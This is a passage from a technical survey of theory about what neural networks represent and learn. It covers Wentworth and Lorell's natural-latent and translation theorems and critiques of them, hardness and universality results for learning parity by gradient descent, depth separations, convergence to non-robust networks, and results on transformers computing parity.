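Suppose that $\Lambda$ mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, and that some other variable $R$ is redundant over them. Wentworth and Lorell prove that $\Lambda$ determines $R$. Their proof uses diagrams, but for variables with discrete values a line of algebra is enough. Fix a value $\lambda$, and let $p$ be the probability that $R = r$ given $\lambda$. Since $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ both equal $R$,

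$$p = P\big(f_1(X_1) = r,\ f_2(X_2) = r \mid \lambda\big) = P\big(f_1(X_1) = r \mid \lambda\big)\,P\big(f_2(X_2) = r \mid \lambda\big) = p^2.$$

The second equality uses mediation. The probability that $R = r$ given $\lambda$ equals its own square, so it must be 0 or 1, which means $\lambda$ determines whether $R = r$.

Every mediator therefore determines the natural latent, which makes it the smallest mediator. It is also the largest redundant variable, because it determines all the others. Two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so they differ only in how they label the same information, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

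### The translation theorem

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives the example of two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about a list of numbers. Alice thinks of the numbers as rolls of a biased die, and Bob uses a big, complicated neural network. When can Alice be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, without knowing anything about how his model works?

Suppose that Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to $X_1$ and $X_2$, and that each has a latent that mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if her latent is natural.

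One direction follows at once. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and Bob's latent mediates, so his determines hers.

For the other direction, Alice's latent must be a function of every mediator Bob might use. He could use $X_1$ or $X_2$, so her latent must be a function of each one alone. It is therefore redundant, and since it mediates by assumption, it is natural. The mediation assumption is needed because a constant is also a function of every mediator, but does not explain any dependence between $X_1$ and $X_2$.

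By the theorem, any model with the right predictions and a mediating latent must contain the information in the natural latent, and natural latents are unique up to relabelling. But the model's latent can also contain information that the natural latent lacks. For example, Bob's latent might record the velocity of every atom in the first chunk, which is enough to calculate the temperature that Alice uses as her latent but includes a huge amount of other information.

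### Two batches of coin flips

Real variables rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the deviations in bits. The redundancy error $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing one observable. The mediation error $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ is the information that the observables still share once the latent is known. Once a mediator is known, the remaining uncertainty about a redundant variable is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits.

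In one example, Carol has a biased coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes the median result (the side that came up more often), and then flips it another 1,000 times. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the first batch determines it exactly and the second almost always has the same median.

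The exception is a coin that is close to fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the second batch leaves much doubt about the median only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. The prior probability of such a bias is about 0.06, and the doubt in that case is roughly one bit, which suggests an error of about 0.06 bits; the exact calculation gives 0.058. According to the theorem, the bias determines the median to within $2 \times 0.058$, or about 0.12 bits. Counting the error for each batch separately improves this bound to 0.058 bits, since the error for the first batch is zero. The true figure is about 0.04 bits.

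But the median isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate. The numbers of heads in the two batches share nearly 4 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than one of those bits. If Carol knows only that most of the first batch were heads, she can't tell whether to expect 510 heads in the second or 900. The bias comes much closer to being a natural latent, since it mediates exactly and either batch gives a good estimate of it. But if Carol treated every flip as a separate observable, the bias would be far from redundant, because a single flip reveals very little about it.

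### What the theorem assumes

The translation theorem is about two Bayesian agents, each with a probability distribution over the observables and its own latents. It assumes that both agents divide the world into the same two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and make the same predictions about them, though they may disagree about everything else. It also assumes that each agent's latent explains all of the dependence between $X_1$ and $X_2$.

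Small failures of mediation or redundancy cause only bounded errors in the conclusion. The theorem gives no such bound if the agents' predictions agree only approximately. Wentworth acknowledges this and points to another version of the result that partly avoids the problem.

Wentworth and Lorell also state that a natural latent need not exist. An exact one exists only if some function of $X_1$ always equals some function of $X_2$, and the observables are independent given that shared value. Suppose $X_1$ is a fair coin flip and $X_2$ is a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. All four combinations can occur, so the only functions that always agree are constants, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are not independent given a constant. The obvious approximations are also poor. A constant leaves 0.53 bits of shared information unexplained. If the latent is $X_1$ itself, someone who sees only $X_2$ still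 has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it.

A weaker condition requires only that, once we have seen either observable, the other gives no more information about the latent. Latents that meet this condition may be easier to find, but they can include random noise that neither observable determines. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* explains that one can search a dataset for such latents by looking for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. The translation theorem needs the stricter kind. The first proof that an approximate latent of the weaker kind implies the existence of one of the stricter kind contained an invalid step, and a new proof followed in August 2026.

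### Applying the theorem to a network

Suppose that Alice is a person and Bob is a trained network. To conclude that the network's activations determine one of Alice's concepts, we would have to show four things:

| Condition | What it means for the network |
|---|---|
| Same predictions | It gives the observables the same probabilities as Alice does |
| Same division | $X_1$ and $X_2$ mean the same thing in both models |
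| Bob's latent mediates | Given the chosen activations, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent under the network's own probabilities |
| Alice's latent is natural | Her concept mediates, and each observable determines it separately |

An image classifier as it stands does not meet even the first condition. It assigns probabilities to labels given an image, but not to the image itself, so it does not predict how one part of a picture relates to another.

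A language model assigns probabilities to text, so $X_1$ and $X_2$ could be the two halves of a document. A recurrent model reads one token at a time and remembers only a state of fixed size. Everything in the first half that affects its predictions about the second half has to pass through this state, so the state mediates between the halves regardless of the model's weights. If, under the model's own probabilities, either half alone is enough to tell whether the document is in English or French, then the state at the midpoint must determine the language. This resembles the parity argument, in which different outputs required different hidden activity.

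The result is much weaker for a transformer, which can use its activations from every earlier token. Together these activations mediate, but one can generally recover the whole first half of the document from them. Bob's latent is then effectively $X_1$, and the theorem shows only that one could determine the language from the text. To draw a conclusion about one layer or a few units, we would have to show that their activations mediate by themselves, and training might not produce a small set that does.

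Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited bandwidth to often represent natural latents, because these are the smallest mediators. They offer this as an intuition and don't prove that any training procedure produces such representations. Wentworth has warned that anyone who tries to apply these ideas directly to language models is probably deeply confused about them.

### The 2023 critique and Wentworth's replies

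Chan and colleagues published their critique two years before the translation theorem. They had written out full proofs of the two early theorems. They thought natural abstractions deserved study, but that readers could easily overestimate what Wentworth had proved.

Their most important objection for interpretability is that the theorems don't account for how a mind encodes information. Some one-to-one functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob uses one to scramble Alice's latent and stores the result as his own, his latent contains all of her information, but she can't recover it in practice. Wentworth agreed completely and said that encoding had become his main focus. The translation theorem doesn't answer this objection, because it proves that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists but puts no limit on how hard it is to find or compute.

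They also objected that the results depend on the choice of variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Each particle's position reveals which side they are on, so that information is redundant. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the displacement between the particles. The centre of mass still reveals the side, but the displacement doesn't, so there is no longer any redundancy.

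Wentworth replied that physics is local, which strongly favours using regions of space as variables over mixtures of distant regions. He added that how we describe each region doesn't affect the results. Jenner was not convinced, since a centre of mass is a reasonable variable even though it combines particles that may be far apart. The translation theorem avoids the question by assuming that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide the world into variables.

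Wentworth also agreed with the criticism that the theory relies on infinite limits. A theory about what survives at unlimited distances leaves out most of the concepts people use. For example, a gear's speed matters across a room but not in another galaxy. The 2025 paper makes progress on this problem because its error bounds apply to finite systems, such as Carol's 2,000 flips.

Chan and colleagues pointed out that no theorem showed that different minds converge, or that natural abstractions are discrete or are small summaries. Wentworth had once described the claim about small summaries as basically proven, but he admitted that he had been overexcited and that a quantity conserved across a system need not be small.

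The later theorem helps only partly with discreteness. Suppose the natural latent over two patches of the gear is the pair (speed, temperature). It is unique only up to relabelling, and (speed + temperature, speed − temperature) is one such relabelling. If the speed is 3 and the temperature is 20, one mind could store (3, 20) and another could store (23, −17). Each can calculate the other's numbers, so the two pairs count as the same latent under the theorem, which therefore doesn't explain why people have separate concepts of speed and temperature.

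Chan and colleagues also criticised the lack of experiments, since Wentworth himself describes the hypothesis as mainly empirical. Wentworth answered that he had run some simple checks on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, and that he was trying to find the right theory quickly rather than build a defensible case for it. He defended his informal proofs on similar grounds, arguing that it is a mistake to formalise ideas before finding the right definitions. Chan and colleagues thought that precision would have exposed errors sooner, and the failed proofs lend some support to their view.

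Wentworth also disagreed with Chan and colleagues about interpretability. He thinks researchers need a mathematical account of the structures in the world before they can say what a network's internals represent. Chan and colleagues replied that researchers usually understand a network's inputs, so they can already test ideas about what its activations mean by working out how the network transforms those inputs. Wentworth accepts that this has worked for small circuits, such as edge detectors, but says it stops working as circuits get larger.

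A later reviewer of the critique noted another gap: the theory has little connection to learning theory. The translation theorem assumes two agents that already predict well. It doesn't address how much data or computation a mind needs to acquire a given abstraction, so it can't show that gradient descent would acquire it.

### Do abstractions depend on the observer?

*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that when minds share concepts, it is almost entirely because the minds are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue, and someone who has never encountered a laptop won't have a concept of one. A system with unlimited memory can treat every case separately and may need no abstractions.

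A system's goals also affect which concepts it forms. The post gives the example of a board of 36 black or white pixels, which a player can change one at a time. System A scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white. System B scores points for making the outer rim white and the middle black. Even with the same sensors and memory limits, A will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B will probably form "rim" and "middle".

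Wentworth replied that only the shared environment is strictly necessary. Different sensors delay convergence but don't prevent it. People can't see infrared or radio waves, for example, but they developed concepts of both once they could build instruments to detect them. Different goals don't prevent convergence either, as long as they require general-purpose abilities. A capable system could work without natural abstractions, but it would typically need vastly more computation or data.

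This reply works well for some unusual goals. For example, an agent might care only about how fast one particular atom in a gas will be moving in an hour. Collisions magnify small errors so quickly that no realistic measurement of the atom helps, and the best available prediction depends on the temperature. But Wentworth has also agreed that what an agent can observe affects which summaries are natural for it. He argues that general agents extend their senses until the differences matter less, which is plausible, but the theorems don't show it.

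The pixel game is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because its starting boards are random. No pixel carries information about any other, so there is no correlation for a natural latent to explain, and "top half" comes entirely from the scoring rule. Suppose instead that an observer sees finished boards, some played by A and some by B, and that both play perfectly. The left and right halves of a board each reveal who played. Once we know who played, the whole board is fixed, so the two halves are independent. The player's identity is therefore an exact natural latent, whatever the observer's goals. One commenter made the related point that if A and B shared a board, A would need B's concepts to predict what B would do.

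The translation theorem already assumes much of the similarity that *Abstractions are not Natural* calls for, because Alice and Bob must predict the same observables, divided in the same way. It doesn't assume that they have the same goals, but an agent's goals may determine which observables it predicts, and the theorem applies only to observables that both agents model well.

Wentworth accepts that it would count heavily against his hypothesis if capable, general-purpose systems with different goals failed to converge. Agreement between trained models is relevant evidence, but a fair test also needs a measure of general capability that doesn't depend on having human concepts. Otherwise, a defender could dismiss any system with alien concepts as not yet capable enough.

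## Theorems about what gradient descent learns

Unlike the theorems about natural latents, learnability theorems involve a training procedure. For ordinary feed-forward networks, researchers have proved that training succeeds in some cases and fails in others. In many of the failures, the network could represent the target function exactly.

### How little the gradient depends on the target

Parity over an unknown subset of bits is the standard example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found that their networks stayed at chance on thirty-bit parity problems, and they proved a bound that helps explain why. For a subset $S$ of the $n$ bits, let $h_S(x)$ be $+1$ if an even number of the bits in $S$ are on, and $-1$ otherwise. There are $2^n$ such functions. Any two different ones agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their product averages to zero.

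Let $p_w(x)$ be the network's output with weights $w$, and let the loss be half the mean squared error. The slope of the loss with respect to one weight $w_j$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p_w(x) - h_S(x))\, g_j(x)\big], \qquad g_j(x) = \frac{\partial p_w(x)}{\partial w_j}.$$

Only the part $-\mathbb{E}[h_S(x)\,g_j(x)]$ depends on the subset. If we treat functions as vectors, its size is the component of $g_j$ in the direction of $h_S$. The parities are $2^n$ perpendicular directions of length 1. By Pythagoras, the squares of $g_j$'s components along them add up to at most $\mathbb{E}[g_j(x)^2]$, its own squared length. The average square over all subsets is therefore at most $\mathbb{E}[g_j(x)^2]/2^n$. Adding up the weights gives

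$$\mathrm{Var}_S\big(\nabla F_S(w)\big) \leq \frac{G(w)^2}{2^n},$$

where $F_S$ is the loss for the subset $S$, and $G(w)^2$, the sum of the $\mathbb{E}[g_j(x)^2]$, measures how strongly the output depends on the weights.

| Bits | Variance at most | Typical effect of the subset on the gradient, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10^{-3}\,G^2$ | $0.03\,G$ |
| 30 | $9 \times 10^{-10}\,G^2$ | $3 \times 10^{-5}\,G$ |
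| 60 | $9 \times 10^{-19}\,G^2$ | $9 \times 10^{-10}\,G$ |

Ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers carry about seven significant digits, so at sixty bits the differences between targets can be lost to rounding. At thirty bits the differences are large enough to store, but they are smaller than the sampling error from random batches. A gradient estimated from $B$ examples has a sampling error of roughly $G/\sqrt{B}$, so reducing the error to the size of the differences would take about $2^{30}$ examples per batch, as many as there are thirty-bit strings. A wider or deeper network doesn't help unless it also makes $G$ enormous.

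The bound depends on the number of candidate targets. If the subset contains exactly three of the thirty bits, there are only 4,060 candidates, and the variance can be as large as $G^2/4060$. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) reports that gradient methods can train two-layer networks on parities of $k$ out of $n$ bits, for fixed $k$, with about $n^{k-1}$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For three bits out of thirty, that is around 900 examples.

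With only one candidate, the bound becomes $G^2$, which rules out nothing. The result therefore concerns a *family* of targets and doesn't show that any particular parity is hard to learn. For example, training could start from weights that already compute the parity of all thirty bits.

### One known parity

In practice, though, the parity of all the bits is also hard for standard networks to learn. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, which need only $k+1$ hidden units to compute the parity of $k$ bits. The weights start from a Gaussian distribution, and each step follows the exact gradient plus a little Gaussian noise. The loss is the negative of the correlation between output and target, so it is 0 when the two are uncorrelated and $-1$ when the network is perfect. They proved that for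 any fixed parity with $k$ large enough, including the parity of all the bits, the loss stays within $e^{-k/18}$ of zero unless the width, the number of steps or another parameter is exponentially large in $k$.

The proof uses the correlation between a hidden unit's on-off pattern and parity. For 100 bits and a unit with random Gaussian weights, this correlation is typically below 0.00001. If all the unit's weights are equal, it is about 0.04, because the unit then counts ones, as in the hand-built parity network. Useful hidden units therefore exist, but random Gaussian initialization almost never produces a unit close to one of them.

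In experiments, training fails on much shorter parities than the theorem covers. With 1,000 hidden units, a million steps and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the theorem applies only to parities of about 1,500 bits or more, but the networks of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues failed to learn parities of 30 bits.

Abbe and colleagues showed that the starting weights matter a great deal. A two-layer ReLU network can learn the full parity perfectly if each hidden weight starts at $+1$ or $-1$ at random. Each hidden unit then counts how many input bits match a random pattern. Whether that count is odd or even gives the parity of the input, up to a flip that depends only on the pattern. Each count therefore determines the parity before any training, and the output layer only has to learn to extract it. With on the order of $n^4$ hidden units, a single step of gradient descent on the output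 weights is enough. If the units' output is capped, on the order of $n^2$ units are enough.

Learning takes exponential time if the starting weights are Gaussian, even with the same architecture, target, loss and update rule. Abbe and colleagues also tried starting points between $\pm 1$ and Gaussian weights by adding Gaussian noise to the $\pm 1$ weights. The network still learns if the noise has a standard deviation of up to order $1/n$, but not if the standard deviation is a large enough constant. So the claim that gradient descent can learn parity with this network is incomplete without a distribution of starting weights.

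### A starting point from which SGD can learn anything learnable

Specially chosen starting weights can help with far more than one parity. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved that if any efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, then SGD can too. The network has polynomial size, and one can construct its starting weights in polynomial time without knowing the target. SGD uses one example at a time and takes polynomially many steps. Unlike universal approximation, this result covers all of Shalizi's ladder, from representing a function to finding it by gradient descent.

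Abbe and Sandon construct a network that works as a computer when SGD trains it. Some parts of the network carry out the steps of a learning algorithm, and they are arranged so that training leaves them unchanged. Other parts serve as memory. Their weights change in a controlled way at each step, which records information about the current example. SGD makes no update when the network already predicts the right label, so those examples would go unrecorded. Adding random bits to the input solves this. For parity, the network can run Gaussian elimination.

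This is consistent with the variance bound, which concerns the gradient *averaged over all inputs*. The gradient from a single example can reveal the example's bits and label, and about $n$ examples determine the subset. Abbe and Sandon point out that the bound therefore doesn't prove that SGD fails.

They also proved a failure theorem for training with full gradients. Suppose that training takes fewer than $2^{n/10}$ steps, each step adds Gaussian noise with a variance of at least $2^{-n/10}$, and the learning rate and the size of the gradients are similarly limited. Then, for large enough $n$, no network of polynomial size trained this way can predict an unknown parity with accuracy above $1/2 + 2^{-n/10}$, whatever its starting weights. The step limit is about a billion for 300 bits but only eight for 30, so this theorem also falls well short of explaining the failures that people see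 on small problems.

The positive result is itself an existence theorem, but about starting weights instead of final ones. It shows that SGD is universal for some choice of network and starting weights, but nobody trains from such weights. Abbe and Sandon say there may be no obvious reason in practice to replace a known learning algorithm with SGD on a network that imitates it. They conjecture that a randomly initialised network fails to learn any function that has almost no correlation with random networks.

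The theorem rules out a general claim that SGD on neural networks cannot learn some efficiently learnable function. Anyone who wants to prove that SGD fails on such a function has to restrict the starting weights, the batch size, the noise or some other part of the training.

### Functions that need depth

Another group of existence theorems compares deep and shallow networks. A *depth separation* is a function that a deep network can represent with few units, while a shallow one would need exponentially many. Matus Telgarsky published a well-known example in 2016. It uses the tent function

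$$T(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x - \tfrac{1}{2}\big),$$

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Applying $T$ to its own output gives two tents, applying it again gives four, and each further layer doubles the number. Twenty layers of two units each produce a zigzag with about a million straight pieces. A network with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLUs and a single input has at most $m+1$ pieces, so it needs about a million units to match what the deep network does with forty.

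People often cite such results to explain why deep networks work well. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proved that gradient descent doesn't learn the most extreme examples, even with a network deep enough to represent them. The paper turns the zigzag into a classification task by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into $2^n$ equal parts, labeled alternately $+1$ and $-1$. With $n = 100$, a trivial predictor has a loss of 1, and no network of ten layers with 100 units each can get the loss down to 0.9999.

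The gradient is tiny for much the same reason that shallow networks do badly. At an ordinary random start, the derivative $g_j(x)$ of the output with respect to a weight is a fairly smooth function of the input. Suppose its slope is at most $L$ in absolute value. Neighbouring intervals have opposite labels, and $g_j$ changes by at most $L/2^n$ between matching points in them, so their contributions to the correlation between $g_j$ and the labels almost cancel. That correlation is therefore at most $L/2^{n+1}$, which is about $5 \times 10^{-7}\,L$ for $n = 20$ and $4 \times 10^{-19}\,L$ for $n = 60$. Unlike the variance bound for parities, this bound applies to a single known target.

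The general theorem replaces the alternating intervals with any bounded target that three-layer networks can't approximate even slightly better than a trivial predictor. Wide enough three-layer networks can approximate any function of limited steepness, including every $g_j$. If the target correlated noticeably with some $g_j$, a three-layer network could therefore approximate the target slightly better than the trivial predictor. Since none can, the correlations are negligible, and so are the gradients. The weights hardly move, and gradient descent makes almost no progress in polynomially many steps.

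So if gradient descent learns a function, a simpler model must be able to approximate it at least weakly. Such an approximation is necessary for learning but doesn't guarantee it. The proof assumes exact gradients, a fixed number of inputs and activation functions smoother than ReLU. The three-layer networks in the comparison can be exponentially wide in the number of inputs. Malach and colleagues note that a similar theorem for SGD with single examples would be far harder to prove, because of the universality result of Abbe and Sandon. Their theorem also doesn't cover several milder depth separations, in which shallow networks seem able to approximate the target roughly but not accurately.

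Safran and Lee (2022), in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, found a milder case in which a deeper network keeps its advantage after training. The target is 1 for inputs within a certain distance of the origin and 0 for all others. Their deeper network has a hidden layer of S-shaped units followed by one more nonlinear step, which clips the output to between 0 and 1. The hidden layer only has to produce a smooth function that drops steeply at the right distance, because the clipping flattens it on both sides. Gradient descent learns this target to any desired accuracy, and the numbers of units, examples and steps it needs grow only polynomially.

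Safran and Lee compared this with networks that have one hidden layer and no clipping. For one family of input distributions, no efficient algorithm can produce such a network with a mean squared error below order $1/d^4$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs that is $10^{-8}$, up to a constant factor, so the advantage matters only if one needs extreme accuracy. The advantage is larger for another family, where standard gradient descent on the shallow network can't efficiently get the error below a fixed constant.

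This is a benefit of depth in training, but a narrow one. The hidden layer keeps its random starting weights, so gradient descent adjusts only the final unit and learns no new features. Safran and Lee acknowledge that their stronger network isn't strictly a three-layer network, because it has no weights after the clipping.

### Choosing fragile networks when robust ones exist

When training does succeed, it still has to end up at one of the many networks that fit the data. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that this choice can be a bad one. They studied two-layer ReLU networks that classify $m$ training examples into two classes. Each example is a point in $d$ dimensions at distance $\sqrt{d}$ from the origin, and each class makes up at least a fixed share of the data. The examples must also be nearly perpendicular to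 one another. If $q$ is the largest inner product between two different examples, ignoring its sign, the theorem requires

$$m \leq \frac{d+1}{3(q+1)}.$$

A robust network exists for such data. It has one hidden unit per example, which switches on only near that example, and an input must move a distance of order $\sqrt{d}$ before its classification changes. That is about as robust as a classifier could be, since the examples are at most $2\sqrt{d}$ apart.

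Gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) ends up elsewhere. Vardi and colleagues use the logistic or the exponential loss. With either, once the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up all the weights reduces the loss further. The weights therefore grow forever and only their direction settles. Earlier work had shown that this direction satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution to

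$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i N_\theta(x_i) \geq 1 \text{ for every example } i,$$

where $y_i$ is the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and $N_\theta$ is the network. This is margin maximisation in weight space: the weights should be as small as possible while every output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. For a linear classifier, it also maximises the distance from the examples to the boundary between the classes. For a network with a hidden layer, it can do the opposite.

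One of the examples in the paper shows how, here with $d = 100$. Example $i$ has the value 10 in coordinate $i$ and 0 in the other 99. The first fifty examples have the label $+1$ and the rest $-1$. Two networks with 100 hidden units both give every training example an output of exactly $+1$ or $-1$, as its label requires:

| | Robust network | Fragile network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit $j$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.2\,x_j - 1)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.1\,x_j)$ |
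| Value of $x_j$ at which it switches on | 5 | 0 |
| Sum of squared weights and biases | 204 | 101 |
| Shortest move known to flip an output | 5 | 2.8 |

The fragile network does better on margin maximisation because it gets the same outputs from smaller weights. But in that network, every coordinate with the value 0 is exactly at the threshold of its hidden unit. Suppose we add 0.4 to each of the last fifty coordinates of an example with the label $+1$, a move of length 2.8. Each of the fifty negative units now contributes $-0.04$, for a total of $-2$, which changes the output from $+1$ to $-1$. The same move has no effect on the robust network, whose units switch on only at 5. With 10,000 dimensions, the robust network withstands any move shorter than 50, while a move of length 2.8 can still flip the fragile network's output.

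Vardi and colleagues prove that something similar happens in *every* network that satisfies the first-order conditions. In such a network, the weights into each hidden unit are a combination of training examples. The sum of the examples labelled $+1$ minus the sum of those labelled $-1$ gives a direction that weakens the units counting towards one class and strengthens those counting towards the other. Moving any training example along this direction or its opposite, by a distance of at most order $\sqrt{d/m}$, flips the network's output. If the number of examples $m$ is proportional to $d$ and their inner products stay bounded, this distance stays bounded too, while the robust network withstands moves of order $\sqrt{d}$. For about $\sqrt{d}$ random examples, the distance is of order $d^{1/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

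The result doesn't depend on the width or the starting weights, as long as training reaches a network that classifies all the examples correctly. The harmful direction depends only on the data, so it works against every network that gradient flow might reach. This matches the familiar observations that one adversarial perturbation often fools a network on many inputs and that perturbations designed for one network often fool others.

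However, the condition on the data is severe. With 10,000 dimensions, it typically allows only about a dozen random examples. An extension permits datasets of any size if the examples with the smallest margin satisfy the same condition. Vardi and colleagues also ran experiments with more examples. They trained networks on up to $d^{1.5}$ random points, with $d$ from 100 to 1,000, so the largest datasets had more than 31,000 examples. At least 92% of the examples had margins within 10% of the smallest, and a single perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$ changed the network's labels for all of these. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference. But the experiments used random labels, and the theorem covers robustness only on the training examples, so neither shows how common such fragility is in networks trained on real images.

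Vardi and colleagues derive adversarial vulnerability from the training procedure, in a setting where the architecture can also represent a robust solution. Their conclusion therefore applies to the trained network, unlike that of Yao, who tried to derive vulnerability from the range of functions that networks can approximate.

### Guarantees for deep networks and transformers

Most proofs of successful training concern networks with two or three layers. Two papers from 2026 prove it for much deeper networks, using data with a hierarchical structure. In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) consider data generated from a label the way a grammar generates a sentence. At each of $L$ levels, every symbol expands into $s$ new symbols according to one of $m$ equally likely rules. The network receives only the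 final string and must recover the label.

They prove that a convolutional network with $L$ layers can learn this from roughly $m^L$ examples, ignoring lower-order factors in the exponent. Earlier researchers conjectured that shallow networks need about $m^{s^L}$, but this remains unproven. With three rules per symbol, two symbols per expansion and four levels, $m^L$ is 81 and $m^{s^L}$ is about 43 million.

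The proof works one layer at a time. If two short strings are expansions of the same symbol, they carry the same information about the label. A bottom layer that learns to predict the label from such strings will therefore treat the two alike. This leaves the next layer a hierarchy with one fewer level. The architecture is a familiar type, but its number of layers and its grouping of the input match the grammar exactly. Ren and colleagues also train the layers separately, whereas people normally train them together.

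In *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, Daniely (2026) proves that residual networks can efficiently learn a hierarchy of labels, even if their architecture doesn't match the hierarchy. Each layer of a residual network adds a correction to the output of the one before, and SGD again trains the network layer by layer. Every training example comes with many labels, some of which are simple functions of the input, others simple functions of those labels, and so on. The training data doesn't specify which labels depend on which. The result holds even when the hierarchy has polynomially many levels, while earlier guarantees covered only functions that circuits of logarithmic depth can compute.

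The intermediate labels make a great difference. An unknown thirty-bit parity fits Daniely's definition if each example also includes the parity of the first two relevant bits, the first three, and so on, because each of these labels depends only on the previous one and one more bit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had seen a similar effect in an experiment. Each input consisted of $k$ pictures of a sloping line, and the network had to give the parity of the slopes. It learned far faster when training also used the slope of the line in each picture. When training used only the final parity, the network made no visible progress at larger values of $k$, even with 20,000 steps instead of 2,500.

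Daniely suggests that the internet provides so many labels, from very simple to very complex, that they probably form such a hierarchy, and that this helps explain the success of large language models. This hypothesis about the data is not part of the theorem. Daniely also notes that the theorem requires each training example to come with all of its labels, while in practice an example usually comes with only one.

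*Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn* proves a convergence rate for transformers learning a function that averages the inputs at certain positions, then applies a linear map and possibly a ReLU or a similar function. Convolution with average pooling is one example. Gradient descent recovers both the positions and the linear map, and the excess loss after $T$ steps is proportional to $1/T$. In experiments on synthetic and real data that didn't fully meet the theorem's assumptions, the loss and the weights still converged as predicted.

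The transformer in the proof has one layer and trains on the exact average loss over Gaussian inputs, which amounts to unlimited data. Its attention depends only on the positions of the inputs, so after training it attends to the same positions whatever the input contains, whereas a language model's attention changes with the text.

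## Parity in transformers: computable but not learned

Transformers have trouble learning the parity of a whole string. The gradient-variance bound can't explain this, because it concerns one unknown parity among many, but here the target is fixed. The task also adds the requirement that a single setting of the weights work for strings of every length.

Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that no such weights exist with *hard* attention, where each head attends only to the position with the highest score. Fixing a small share of the bits can make every head attend to only a few positions. The output then depends on at most $c$ of the remaining bits, where $c$ doesn't grow with the length of the string. So in a long enough string, at least one unfixed bit has no effect on the output, even though flipping it changes the parity.

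Real transformers use *soft* attention, a weighted average over all positions. For these, Hahn proved only that flipping one of $n$ bits changes the output by $O(1/n)$. A transformer could still classify every string correctly, but the probability it assigns to the correct answer would approach 1/2 as the strings got longer. Hahn noted that proving equally strong limits on accuracy would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

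### Weights that compute parity

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, found weights with which a two-layer transformer computes parity. The transformer reads a marker token followed by the string. Let $n$ be the number of tokens and $k$ the number of ones.

1. In the first layer, a head averages over all tokens equally, which gives $k/n$.
2. A small ReLU network at each position $i$ compares $k/n$ with that position's own label, $i/n$. It outputs $1/n$ if $i = k$ and 0 otherwise.
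3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even ones. The difference between their outputs is positive if $k$ is odd and negative if $k$ is even.

In tests on strings of up to 1,000 bits, the network was always right, but its confidence was low, as Hahn's result predicts. With the construction's free constant set to 1, it gives the right answer a probability of only about 0.50004 when $n = 100$.

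Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, can fix this. It divides a list of activations by $\sqrt{\text{variance} + \varepsilon}$, where the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If $\varepsilon = 0$, it can turn even a tiny difference into a confident answer. Hahn's bound then doesn't apply, because it assumes that each step of the computation has limited steepness. Implementations always use a positive $\varepsilon$, so the bound applies to them.

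Chiang and Cholak then trained transformers with the same numbers of layers and heads and the same positional labels, but these failed to learn parity, as did transformers with many other settings. To see why, they took the hand-built network and varied one weight, the one that produces $k/n$. Near its correct value of 1, the loss and accuracy oscillated rapidly. The second step of the construction explains the oscillation. If the weight is 1.002 and the string has 500 ones, the network marks position 501 instead of 500 and gives the wrong answer. At 1.004 it marks position 502 and gives the right answer again. The slope of the loss at a typical point therefore gives little information about where the solution is.

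This is only one solution, and others might be easier to reach. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) removed several of the solution's unrealistic features. Their transformer has four layers, uses soft attention, needs no layer normalisation, and has positional labels that don't depend on the length of the string. They also proved that one layer is never enough. But these results are still about which weights exist, and explaining why training fails requires a property that every solution shares.

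### Sensitive functions have sharp minima

That property is sensitivity. Let $s(x, f)$ be the number of single-bit changes to the string $x$ that change $f(x)$. The average sensitivity of $f$ is the mean over all strings of length $n$:

$$\mathrm{as}_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_x s(x, f).$$

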